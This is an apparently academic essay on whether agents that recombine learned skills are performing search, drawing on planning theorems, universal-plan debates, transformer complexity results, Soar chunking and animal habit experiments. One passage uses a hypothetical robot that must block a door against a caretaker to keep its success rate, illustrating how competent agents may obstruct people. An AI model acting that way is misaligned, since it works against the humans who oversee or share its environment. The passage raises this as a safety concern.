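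### What the selection rule is

An agent that runs skills in sequence needs a rule for choosing the next skill each time one stops. This rule can be a table of cues, a set of scores learned by trial and error, or a planner that predicts where each skill would lead. Sutton and colleagues show that planning and learning methods can both use the same skills, which they call options.

When skills are nested, each outer skill has its own rule for choosing among inner ones, and these rules can be of different kinds. For example, a traveller may compare several flights by price and arrival time, then call a taxi without considering any alternative.

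A blend needs a rule that sets how much each skill or feature counts. Alegre and colleagues train a network to set these weights, whereas Todorov's formula computes them without choosing anything. For the fruit picker, the weights come from the customer's wishes, and the agent compares the four scores. Barreto and colleagues say that this comparison corresponds "in some sense" to planning, though whether it already counts as search is debatable. Researchers have also begun to test whether people choose in a similar way, for instance in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*.

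An agent may decide to apply a skill to a new object mostly based on what it perceives. For example, seeing something with flat sides standing on the floor may trigger a robot's skill for pushing crates, so it starts to push. Another robot might instead predict which of a cabinet, a chair and a cardboard box would hold its weight, and push that one under the switch.

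## Whether choosing a combination of skills to reach a goal is already search

There is a simple argument that an agent can't recombine skills to reach new goals without searching. It has four premises:

1. A new task needs a combination of skills that the agent never practised as a whole.
2. There are too many combinations for the agent to store them all or try them all.
3. An agent that succeeds at many different goals must therefore choose a combination by what it would bring about.
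4. Choosing a combination by what it would bring about is search.

The predicting robot fits all four premises. If every capable agent fits them too, the cue-driven robot is a special case that works only because its trainers prepared it for one goal in one room. Much of the argument is right, but "choosing by what it would bring about" is ambiguous, and the conclusion depends on which meaning we use.

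### When the surroundings prompt each skill

The cue-driven robot lights the lamp with a new combination of skills, but it chooses only one skill at a time, never the combination as a whole. The psychologist Robert Epstein explained some apparently insightful behaviour in pigeons in much the same way.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) gives an even simpler case. In a maze without loops, someone who follows the left-hand wall always reaches the end. If the maze has 20 forks with two branches each, there are about a million ways to pick a branch at every fork, but the wall-follower doesn't compare them. Altair argues that success in a narrow range of environments reveals little about how an agent works inside.

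The roboticist Rodney Brooks took this idea much further. *General agents contain world models* recounts his 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model. On this view, agents can produce all intelligent behaviour by repeatedly looking and acting, without learning explicit representations of their surroundings.

But the same scene can call for different skills, depending on the goal. Suppose the robot is standing at the locked door with the key in its hand. If its goal is to light the lamp, it should unlock the door, but if its goal is to return the key to the caretaker's office, it should walk away. The scene alone can't cue the right skill for both goals, so the cue has to include the goal.

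Because of this, most of the first premise still holds. An agent with many goals may never choose a whole combination in advance, but it still has to choose each skill to suit the goal. A series of such choices makes up a suitable combination.

### How many combinations there are

If an agent can use any of its skills at each step, the number of possible sequences is the number of skills raised to the power of the number of steps. Five skills in 4 steps give 5⁴ = 625 sequences. A robot that tried one sequence a minute would take about ten and a half hours to try them all. Twenty skills in 10 steps give 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³ sequences, which would take the same robot more than 19 million years.

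Engineers often welcome this growth. In *Learning composable models of parameterized skills*, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017) want robots to learn new skills in a form that combines flexibly with their existing ones. They call the resulting growth in a robot's abilities a "(good!) combinatorial explosion". A robot with twenty skills that learns one more gains more than six trillion new ten-step sequences.

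The agent's problem is easier than these numbers suggest, because it can store the next skill to use in each situation instead of storing whole sequences. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) describes a robot that has to get a key and open a lock. It can approach the key, approach the lock, pick up the key and use it. Only four yes-or-no facts matter for planning with these skills: whether the robot is near the key, is next to the lock, and holds the key, and whether the lock is open. There are over a million ten-step sequences of the four skills, but the four facts allow at most 16 situations, so a table with 16 rows is enough for any one goal.

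The number of situations also multiplies, doubling with each new yes-or-no fact. Forty facts give about a trillion situations, and every goal needs its own table. No agent could fill in all those rows by practising them one at a time.

But a learned rule can cover many rows. "If the thing you need is behind a locked door, get the key first" applies to any locked door and any goal that requires something behind it. A neural network that takes in a situation and a goal might learn thousands of such regularities and pick a good next skill for a pair that wasn't in its training data. The second premise is therefore true of lists and of trial and error, but it doesn't rule out a learned rule that generalizes.

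Someone who thinks the two computations are the same can reply that a short rule that succeeds so widely must contain some planning. Altair is trying to make this idea precise. A look-up table needs a row for every sequence of observations the agent might receive, so limiting the length of an agent's description would exclude large tables. Altair suspects that the short policies that still do well in many environments tend to contain a world model, a part that proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, and some representation of what the agent values. This is reasonable, but Altair says it is not yet even a conjecture, because nobody has defined most of the terms. Altair also allows that some policies might perform perfectly in the long run without any such structure.

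### What an agent must know to judge a plan

The third premise is the most important, and two mathematical results bear on it. Konidaris and colleagues show exactly which facts an agent needs about its skills to plan with them. They assume the agent already has a set of skills and can tell whether it can start a skill right now, but doesn't know in advance every situation in which it could.

A plan is a sequence of skills o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, together with a set Z of situations in which the agent might begin. The plan is feasible if the agent is certain to be able to carry out every step. To check this, the agent needs two things. One is the start set Iⱼ of each skill oⱼ. The other is the image Im(X, o), which is the set of all situations that could result from using skill o somewhere in the set X. The agent sets Z₀ = Z and then repeatedly computes

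Zⱼ = Im(Zⱼ₋₁, oⱼ)

The plan is feasible exactly when Zⱼ₋₁ ⊆ Iⱼ at every step, meaning that the agent can start the next skill from any situation it might be in by then.

Suppose the lamp robot considers a plan to fetch the key, unlock the door and press the switch. The key starts within reach, so the robot can fetch it. The image of that step is the same corridor with the key in the robot's hand, which is in the start set for unlocking the door. After unlocking it, the robot is on the floor by the open door and can't reach the switch, so the plan fails at the third step. Konidaris and colleagues treat the goal as one more skill, which the agent can start only once it has reached the goal, so the same check covers both whether the agent can carry out a plan and whether the plan reaches the goal.

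The start sets and images are sufficient because the check works for any plan, and necessary because any other correct check would have to express the same conditions.

The first version of the theorem requires certainty. If the robot drops the key even once in a thousand tries, the image includes a state with the key on the floor, and the whole plan may count as infeasible. A second version uses probabilities instead of sets. It multiplies the chances that each skill can start, given that the earlier ones worked. With five skills and a chance of 0.95 at each step, the robot has about a 77 percent chance of carrying out the plan.

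Images can be arbitrarily hard to compute, but they are simple for skills that always end in the same small set of situations, wherever they start. An agent with such skills only needs to know, for each ordered pair, whether the second skill can follow the first. With 20 skills, there are 400 pairs. If each skill is a point with arrows to the skills that can follow it, planning means finding a path through these 20 points. Choosing a good ten-step sequence might therefore take very little work, even though there are ten trillion of them.

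The outcome of many skills depends on where the agent starts. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of walking through the door you are facing, which can lead to very different rooms, and suggest splitting such a skill into one for each door. They also allow for skills that change some facts and leave the rest alone, as when the lamp robot fetches the key without moving the crate. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) describes a method that does not rely on this kind of condition. *Learning Portable Representations* identifies another shortcoming, that the descriptions the agent learns are tied to its current task.

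Konidaris and colleagues tested their approach in a simulated playroom whose state takes 33 numbers to describe. The hardest of three goals was to make a monkey cry out, which took 13 steps. They translated the start sets and effects of the agent's skills into a standard planning language and gave them to an existing planning program. It found a plan in under 3 milliseconds after visiting 30 points in the search. A simple program that tried shorter plans first and worked directly with the sets visited 667 points and took about 3 seconds.

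The researchers added search to this experiment by running a separate planner. The list of start sets and effects doesn't search by itself. The theorem concerns what an agent needs to judge plans. The cue-driven robot never judges a plan, so the theorem doesn't require it to know the image of any skill.

### What an agent's choices reveal

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, comes closer to the third premise, because its theorem shows what an agent must have learned if it succeeds at many goals. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that an action taken in a given state always has the same chances of each result. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random.

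A goal in the theorem is a sequence of subgoals, such as getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or an either-or choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate is δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Now let P be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some next state. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can work out an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

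|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07. The same bound holds for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, provided it maintains that relative success rate for goals of depth 901. Even an agent that often fails at long tasks therefore needs accurate information about the world to succeed as often as it does.

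The proof relies on giving the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose a faulty switch briefly lights a lamp on 70 percent of presses. A robot's goal is *either* to raise its left arm and then have the lamp light at most k times in ten presses, *or* to raise its right arm and then have the lamp light more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the switch works, so it can only pick the more likely option. If k is 6, the chance of at most 6 successes is about 35 percent, and a good robot raises its right arm. If k is 7, the chance of at most 7 successes is about 62 percent, and it raises its left. An observer who tries every k from 0 to 10 sees the robot change arms at 7 and can infer that the switch works roughly seven times in ten.

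The robot may have predicted the outcomes and compared them, or it could have practised each of the 11 questions during training and kept a list of which arm did better. In the second case, the 11 answers together encode how reliable the switch is, but at run time the robot only looks up one answer, without predicting any outcomes.

The theorem has this gap because it uses only the agent's policy. The observer would therefore recover the same world model from a planner and from a list with the same answers. Richens and colleagues acknowledge the gap and note that people often handle new tasks with quick heuristics or by treating them like similar old ones.

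The theorem implies less about agents with very short horizons. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent doesn't have to learn a world model if it only ever has to bring about a result with its next action. To light a lamp immediately, for example, such an agent needs to know only which of two buttons is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1, so nobody can recover the chances from its behaviour.

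They also tried their method on an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that answered every either-or question by tossing a coin would reveal nothing. In the proof for partly hidden environments, the best policy makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random. This works because the goals have no deadline, so the agent eventually makes all the necessary visits. Cifuentes notes that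 a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. Under the theorem, an observer could recover a model of the whole environment from an agent that moves at random nearly all the time, which makes it even clearer that a recoverable model is not a sign of planning.

Together, the two theorems imply that a sufficiently general agent has what it would need for search. An agent that succeeds at enough long goals has information about what each action leads to. Anyone who has this information and knows how the agent's skills work can calculate where each skill would lead, which is what an agent needs to judge plans. This is a serious problem for Brooks's view that agents can do without any knowledge of how the world works, at least if they have to manage long and varied goals. But neither theorem gives any reason to think the agent actually compares plans.

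### What it means to choose by results

Suppose two colleagues both take the number 7 bus to work. One looked up the traffic this morning and predicted that the 7 would be faster than the 12. The other tried both buses years ago, found that the 7 was faster, and has taken it ever since without thinking. Both take the 7 because of how quickly it gets them to work, but only the first compares predictions before leaving.

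If "choosing by what it would bring about" describes both commuters, the third premise is plausible, and the theorem by Richens and colleagues supports it. But the fourth premise is then false for search in the strict sense, because the second commuter doesn't compare anything at run time. If the phrase describes only the first commuter, the fourth premise is true, but the theorem no longer supports the third, because an agent like the second commuter could satisfy the theorem. So the argument doesn't prove that a capable agent searches in the strict sense.

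Some people include search in the definition of pursuing a goal. The forum post *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* defines goal-driven behaviour as requiring an internal goal, a world model, and a mechanism that runs the model repeatedly while the agent searches for the best actions. People can define the term this way, but then whether a particular agent is goal-driven depends on its inner workings, and its success at many tasks doesn't settle the question. The post also describes a spectrum from look-up tables filled in by training to agents that model their environment.

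The commuter who relies on habit has only one destination, but an agent given a goal it never practised can't have stored the answer. It must do some work at run time to connect the goal with what it knows about consequences. This is the best reply for someone who thinks choosing a combination of skills is already search, but it doesn't show that the agent generates and compares candidates. The fruit-picking agent with stored totals compares its options without working out what will happen along the way. A network might turn a goal and a situation directly into an action without comparing options, as the least-squares formula turns data into a slope. How widely this can work depends partly on the resources needed to store answers instead of computing them.

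The argument is much stronger if "search" means general-purpose search in Wentworth's sense. An agent that achieves many new goals by combining its skills nearly meets that definition, however it works internally. The only difference is that it may choose one skill at a time and never produce a whole plan.

This weaker conclusion still matters for safety. Suppose the lamp robot has a 40 percent chance of success if the caretaker can come in through the back door, and a 95 percent chance if it blocks the door with the spare crate. If its failure rate is at most 0.1 even in this situation, it must succeed at least 85.5 percent of the time (0.9 × 95 percent). It therefore has to block the door, or do something about as effective, whether it compares plans or follows a learned rule. Someone who expects a recombining robot to leave the door alone is assuming that its competence doesn't extend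 to caretakers. That assumption may be reasonable for a robot trained only with keys and crates, but it becomes less reasonable as training covers more of the world.

### Whether search is itself built from skills

Search might also be a form of recombination. A chess player who thinks ahead has learned to come up with plausible moves, picture the board after each one, judge the position, and stop when she has thought for long enough. Each of these is a skill, so her search looks like recombination.

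The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave a reason to think that planning must rest on something of this kind. His address *Knowing How and Knowing That* attacks the doctrine that doing something is never itself an exercise of intelligence, and that any intelligence lies in a separate act of theorising that guides it. According to this doctrine, a good cook first considers the rules of cooking and then applies them. But she can consider rules well or badly, for example by wasting an hour on rules about pastry when she is making soup. To consider them intelligently, she would first have to consider rules about considering rules, and before that further rules, and so on forever, so she would never start cooking. Ryle made the argument again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

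The same reasoning applies to planning. If every intelligent act needed prior planning, then planning, which people can also do intelligently or stupidly, would need prior planning too. People can plan some of their planning. For example, a chess player may decide to spend ten minutes thinking about an attack and two about her defence. But she can't plan every step of her thinking, so at some point she has to do something intelligent that she didn't plan.

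The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains that by "knowing-that" Ryle meant considering instructions, such as recipes, to guide one's actions, and by "knowing-how" the ability to act intelligently without considering them. He held that knowing-how comes first. His regress argument was about consulting instructions rather than predicting what an action will lead to, but it only requires that people can do the prior thinking well or badly, which is true of both.

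A common reply is that the thinking behind an intelligent act might happen automatically, without being a further intelligent act, so there is no regress. This may successfully defend the view that intelligence always involves knowledge of facts. But it also implies that planning rests on processes the agent did not plan, which is the point that matters here.

This is a problem for the strongest version of the four-premise argument, in which every choice among skills is a search. A search involves choices of its own. The chess player has to decide whether to look at another move or stop, and whether to picture the board or count the pieces. If each of those choices took another search, she could never finish a search. So at least some of the rules agents use to select skills must work without searching.

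It doesn't follow that search is only recombination. The routines used in a search needn't be learned. STRIPS, for example, searched for plans using procedures its programmers wrote. A procedure can also do something that none of its steps does alone, as long division divides one large number by another through steps that are each simpler. Similarly, a set of routines can together compare plans even if none of them does so individually.

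An agent can acquire search by recombining skills. A student might learn to picture how pieces move in one game and to judge who is ahead in another. In a third game, she pictures a few moves, judges the resulting positions and plays the move that looks best. She is recombining skills, because she has never practised this combination, and she is also searching, because she compares moves by their predicted results. A trained network might do the same if some cue sets off a routine for thinking ahead. So even if an agent is described as a bundle of skills, we still have to find out whether looking ahead is one of them.

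## Whether the two differ as computations

Whether an agent's skills include looking ahead matters only if looking ahead is a different computation from following cues. Two processes can differ in what they do, the steps they go through, how much more computation they need as the problem grows, and how they respond when a goal or a fact changes. Each difference suggests a test, and two processes can count as the same by one test but not by another.

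### Four tests

Two processes are the same by the behaviour test if they always give the same output for the same input. Noson Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, points out that no procedure can decide this for every pair of programs. It is easy to check for a robot that faces only a few situations, since someone can try them all.

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that the behaviour test is inadequate because two systems could behave alike and differ in intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to, say, an hour long. It answers by looking up the conversation so far and printing the stored reply. Nobody who talked to it for an hour could tell it from an intelligent speaker, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because its programmers had done all the thinking. The machine would be far too large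 to build, but Block's argument requires only that such a machine is possible in principle.

The steps test compares what happens between input and output. David Marr, who studied vision, separated three levels for describing a system: what it computes and why, the procedure and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A shop till and a child counting on her fingers both add, but they differ at the two lower levels. If recombination and search differ, they differ at the middle level. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems strongly equivalent only if they match at this level, running the same procedure with the same basic operations. The basic operations matter because one system may do in a single step what takes another many.

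One test compares how much more time and memory two processes need as problems get bigger. Pylyshyn used people's response times this way, as evidence about steps that nobody can see. For example, someone who works out 7 × 8 by adding sevens will take longer over 7 × 12, while someone who remembers the answers will take about the same time for both.

In the change test, someone alters a goal or a fact and sees how the process responds, or how much of its stored information needs correcting. Suppose one café clerk adds up the prices in each order and another has memorized the totals for all the usual orders. If coffee goes up by ten pence, the first clerk has to learn one new price, but the second has to relearn every total that includes coffee.

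### Four versions of the lamp robot

Suppose the lamp robot's building is described by 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the crate is under the switch and whether the front door is locked. That gives 2³⁰ situations, a little over a billion. A goal can require each fact to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so there are 3³⁰ goals, about 200 trillion.

The table robot stores the right next skill for every pair of a situation and a goal. Its table has

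2³⁰ × 3³⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²³

entries. At a billion entries a second, it would take about seven million years to fill in, and one more fact would make it six times as large. Using the table is quick, though, because the robot only has to find one entry.

The rule robot has learned a few thousand rules, like the one about getting the key first, and each rule applies to many situations and goals. The cue-driven robot is a small rule robot with only one goal.

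The stored-predictions robot works much like the fruit picker. It has 20 long routines, including one that lights the lamp by going through the front door and another that goes through a back door. For each situation and routine, it stores a list of which facts will be true when the routine ends. Given a goal, it checks the 20 lists for its current situation and picks a routine whose list fits the goal. It needs about 21 billion lists, roughly ten trillion times fewer than the number of entries in the table, because the same lists serve every goal.

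The searching robot is the same as the predicting robot, except that it works in a bigger building. It still stores only what each skill needs and what each skill changes. New facts take up little extra memory, but longer plans can greatly increase the running time.

Suppose someone gives the robots a new goal of lighting the lamp while leaving the front door locked. On another day, builders brick up the front door, but the 30 facts don't include this change. All four robots will go to the front door as usual. The table below shows what it takes to correct them.

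| Robot | Response to the new goal | Correction after the builders have been |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Finds the entry for it | New entries for every situation and goal that used to send it through the front door |
| Rules | Succeeds if rules from similar goals carry over | None if it learned to try another way in when a door won't open, otherwise new training |
| Stored predictions | Succeeds if one of its 20 routines ends that way | New lists for every routine that uses the front door, in every situation where it could start |
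| Search | Works out a new plan | One line, about what unlocking the front door achieves |

The table robot handles the new goal as well as the searching robot does. It would also go straight to the back door if one of the 30 facts recorded whether the front door was usable. If its entries match the searching robot's choices, the two robots behave the same in every situation they can perceive. They still count as different computations because they go through different steps, the resources they need grow in different ways, and a change that nobody planned for takes one correction in the searching robot but a vast number in the table robot.

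The rule robot is harder to classify because its rules may be simple cues, or they may be steps in a procedure that works out where each skill leads. It probably resembles a trained network more than the others do.

### Where one algorithm ends and another begins

A critic could say that the four robots are only points on a scale. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) give this view some support in *When are two algorithms the same?*, where they argue that no precise rule can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm".

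One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller from the larger. From 48 and 18, this gives 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder, which takes three divisions instead of four subtractions. For 1,000,000 and 1, it takes one division instead of 999,999 subtractions. The two versions can differ greatly in the number of steps they take, yet most mathematicians call both of them the Euclidean algorithm. The difference disappears on a very simple computer, where the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly.

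Blass and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on why someone is asking. A programmer running the method may care about its speed, while a mathematician using it in a proof cares about the idea behind it.

They also describe a chain of programs from a decision tree to a look-up table. The tree contains 63 yes-or-no questions on six levels, and each answer determines the next question. The first program follows the tree and asks only six questions. The last asks all 63 and looks up the combination of answers in a table with 2⁶³ rows. Each program in between asks the first k questions together, looks up the answers in a table with 2ᵏ rows, and follows the tree from there. Raising k by one seems like a minor change in bookkeeping, but 62 such changes turn the first program into the last.

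A similar chain of intermediate cases connects the robots. A robot could imagine every sequence of k skills and then look up a stored score for the situation each one leads to. It relies almost entirely on these scores when k is 1, and doesn't need them when k is large enough for it to reach the goal in its imagination. Chess programs commonly work between these extremes.

The critic is right that there is no sharp boundary between looking up an answer and working it out. The ends of the chain can still differ, just as a heap of sand differs from a single grain even though nobody can say which grain makes it a heap. If sameness depends on purpose, someone who worries about plans that no trainer rewarded should care most about the change test, because it shows what an agent does in situations its training didn't cover.

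### The dispute over universal plans

In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed that robots act on "universal plans", which store a response to every situation in advance. Two years later, Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* that such plans would take far too much storage for any interesting task.

He defines a universal plan as any function from situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately. With n independent yes-or-no sensors, there are 2ⁿ situations. If the robot also has a switches that turn its basic actions on or off, there are

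(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)

possible universal plans. Ginsberg then counts the circuits that could hold such a plan. A circuit of g simple gates, each with two inputs, can take at most

16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ

forms. Suppose the robot has 30 sensors and one switch. The number of universal plans is then 2 raised to a power of more than a billion. The number of circuits with a million gates is at most 2 raised to a power of about 44 million, so a million gates are too few for nearly all of the plans. In general, a typical plan needs on the order of 2ⁿ gates, which means that each new sensor roughly doubles the size of the circuit.

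Ginsberg thought everyday tasks are irregular enough for this to matter. Someone stacking blocks while a baby keeps moving them might carry two blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the choice may depend on whose baby it is. A chess player who attacks the opponent's queen can assume the opponent will move it, and think again if that doesn't happen. A universal plan has to include a response to every move the opponent could make, however foolish.

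Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument applies only to arbitrary functions. The same argument would prove vision impossible, because images have so many pixels. Real tasks have structure that lets a program use a far smaller circuit. Ginsberg partly conceded the point. A planning program also runs on a collection of gates, and he thought planning could work only because the environment is predictable.

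To show what structure can do, Chapman took up Ginsberg's problem of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 362,880 arrangements, which Ginsberg thought was too many for a universal plan unless it had sensors made for the problem. Chapman spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that copies any stack it sees. It has a circuit of only 152 gates and a visual system that tracks a few marked points. Blockhead marks the bottom block of the stack it is copying and finds another block with the same letter. It moves anything on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place, and moves its mark up to the next letter. Chapman ran it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them without having to distinguish most of them, because it doesn't matter which blocks are in the way.

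Chapman's program Blockhead combines simple routines in orders that nobody listed, without predicting what its moves will lead to. This is good evidence that the number of situations is a poor guide to whether a task needs search. But stacking blocks is an easy case, because putting a block on the table never makes the goal unreachable. Chapman concedes that his more ambitious program, Pengi, works in only one domain, doesn't improve with practice, and can't recognize certain kinds of new situations. He also accepts that many tasks require people to make and use plans.

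Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended universal plans as caches, which use memory to store answers that an agent would otherwise spend time working out again. This brought him close to Ginsberg, who had no objection to storing responses to likely situations, or even to "vaguely likely ones". Ginsberg insisted only that an agent must plan again when something unexpected happens, or else stay limited by what its designers foresaw. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, separates plans that specify an action for every situation from caches that mostly store the results of earlier planning. The remaining dispute was largely about how much structure everyday tasks have, which can't be determined by counting circuits.

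### Small, fast and complete

Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, later replaced the counting argument with a theorem about structured problems. They prove that, for some planning problems, no small, fast universal plan can reach the goal whenever the goal is reachable. Small and fast means that the plan's size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes of harder and harder problems, doesn't collapse into its lower levels, as most computer scientists believe. They turn logic puzzles of a given size into planning problems that have the same skills and differ only in the starting situation. A small, fast universal plan would then solve every puzzle of that size quickly, which would make the hierarchy collapse.

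A universal plan is trivial to build if it can be as large or as slow as we like. With unlimited memory, an agent can store the right action for every situation in a huge decision tree. With unlimited time, it can run a planner before each step and take only the first action of the plan it finds. The table robot and the searching robot are therefore two ways of building the same universal plan, though in hard cases the first needs too much memory and the second too much time.

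The planner in this construction must always find a shortest plan. Suppose a robot could light a lamp right away. Instead, when the window is shut, it plans to open the window and then light the lamp, and when the window is open, it plans to shut the window and then light the lamp. Either plan works if the robot carries it out in full, but a robot that replans after every action will open and shut the window forever.

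The theorem limits any method that is both small and fast, including a search that has to stop after a short time, so it doesn't show that search is better than rules. But unlike a rule that always takes the same number of steps, a search can keep going when a problem turns out to be hard.

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) shows that in planning of the kind that STRIPS did, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and that solving it probably takes an enormous amount of time in the worst case. The result holds even if each skill requires at most two facts to be true and changes at most two. The plan itself can also be extremely long. For example, running 30 switches through all their settings, like the digits of a counter,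 takes more than a billion steps. Bylander notes that these results apply to both deliberative and reactive planners.

Other planning problems can be solved quickly, including those where each skill changes only one fact and never requires a fact to be false. A slightly modified version of stacking blocks is one of these, because an agent can always put every block on the table and then build the stacks from the bottom up. This helps explain how Blockhead can succeed with so few gates. But Jonsson and Backstrom cite a 1994 proof by Selman that, assuming a closely related conjecture, a small universal plan can't always stack blocks in the fewest possible moves. So whether rules can replace search may depend on how good the solution has to be, even for the same task.

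These theorems all concern the worst cases of problems that can grow without limit. They don't show how often a robot in one building will meet a hard case, and for any building of fixed size, some table works.

### Networks with a fixed number of layers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pass their input through a fixed number of layers before producing each word. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that, as a result, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that parallel circuits of fixed depth can solve. Such a circuit can do many operations at once, but it can't carry out a chain of steps that gets longer as the problem grows.

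Route-finding seems to need such a chain. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that no transformer that answers immediately can determine, for maps of every size, whether one-way streets connect one place to another. Like the theorem about universal plans, this result depends on standard conjectures. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives a similar argument for two-way streets. Combining skills can be the same kind of problem, since planning with simple enough skills also means finding a path.

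Merrill and Sabharwal then work out how much the transformer gains from writing down intermediate steps before answering. The transformer reads everything it has written each time it produces a word, so the steps serve as a memory. In the table, n is the length of the problem.

| Number of written steps | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| About log n | Little or nothing more, and still not route-finding on one-way streets |
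| About n | Imitate any machine that reads the problem once and has a fixed number of internal states |
| About n² | Determine whether a route exists on one-way streets |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

For a problem 1,000 words long, log n is about 10 steps and n² is a million. The gains in the table are for an idealized transformer with a slightly altered design. They describe what it could do with the right internal values, which training may not find.

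Transformers still cannot solve unlimited planning problems of the kind Jonsson and Backstrom studied if the number of written steps grows only as a fixed power of n. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that this many steps let transformers match any circuit whose size grows as a fixed power of n, but by the theorem about universal plans, those circuits cannot solve the problems either.

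On small maps, on the other hand, a transformer may not need to write anything. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer with d layers can determine whether a route exists on any map with up to

2^((d − 20)/2)

places. This comes to 1,024 places for 40 layers and about a million for 60. The transformer repeats a pair of layers, and each repetition doubles the length of the routes it has checked, so ten repetitions are enough for routes of up to 1,024 streets. Training may still fail to produce this solution. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) recounts earlier findings that leading language models were almost perfect on small maps of this kind, but that transformers had more trouble learning the task as the maps grew.

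We can't use these results to sort networks into those that search and those that don't, because the number of steps limits which computations a network can perform but doesn't determine which one it performs. The 40-layer transformer checks a great many routes at once without writing down any steps, and some people would call that search. A transformer that writes out a long multiplication takes many steps but doesn't compare any options.

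### Turning search into rules

A single agent can also change from searching to following rules as it gains experience. Soar, a problem-solving program that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, does this through a process called chunking.

Soar normally uses rules to choose what to do in the current situation. When the rules don't determine a choice, Soar treats the choice as a new problem and can try out the options in a simulation. After finding an answer, it traces which facts the answer depended on. It then stores a new rule, called a chunk, with those facts as its conditions and the answer as its result. The next time the same facts hold, Soar applies the chunk instead of searching.

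Suppose a Soar robot is in the room with the lamp and has no rule about whether to climb the crate or push it first. It simulates climbing and finds that the switch is still out of reach. It then simulates pushing the crate under the switch and climbing up, which works. Soar stores the result as a new chunk, a rule to push first when the robot is on the floor, its target is too high to reach, and the crate is not under the target. The search didn't use the colour of the walls, so the chunk doesn't include it as a condition and also works in rooms with different walls. A single search can therefore produce a rule that covers many situations the robot has never seen.

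A chunk can also preserve a mistake. If the robot's simulation left out the fact that some crates are too weak to stand on, the chunk will leave it out too. The searching robot needs only one correction to its information about crates, but the Soar robot may go on using chunks it built before the correction.

The Soar robot makes the same choice before and after it builds the chunk, so the behaviour test shows no difference. The steps test and the cost test show a clear difference, because with the chunk the robot chooses faster and without imagining actions first. It can still search, and will do so when its rules don't settle what to do. Someone who watched it only in familiar rooms would take it for a cue-driven robot. To find out that it can plan, she would have to put it in a situation for which it has no chunk.

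## Experiments meant to tell habit from planning in animals and people

Psychologists who study rats and people can't always tell habit from planning by watching familiar behavior, just as someone who sees the Soar robot only in familiar rooms can't tell how it chooses its actions. A rat that presses a lever for food may expect the food and want it, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger the press. As *Instrumental Actions* explains, the strength of a habit depends on what was rewarding in the past, not on what the animal wants now or what the action would now bring about. Experimenters therefore train an action, change what the animal wants or how its surroundings work, and test whether it chooses differently before it can learn from the results.

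### Making the food unwanted

In outcome devaluation, an experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the rat dislike the food while it is away from the lever, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers food. If food still arrived, the rat could learn to press less from tasting it, without predicting anything. When no food arrives, the rat will press less than one that still likes the food only if it connects pressing with the food and the food with its new distaste. Psychologists usually take continued pressing as a sign of habit.

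*Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a classic experiment by Adams and Dickinson (1981). Rats pressed a lever for one food and got another food for free. Adams and Dickinson then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and others an aversion to the free food. When tested without food, the rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed significantly less than the rats averse to the free food. A general loss of appetite can't explain this difference, since both groups had acquired an aversion.

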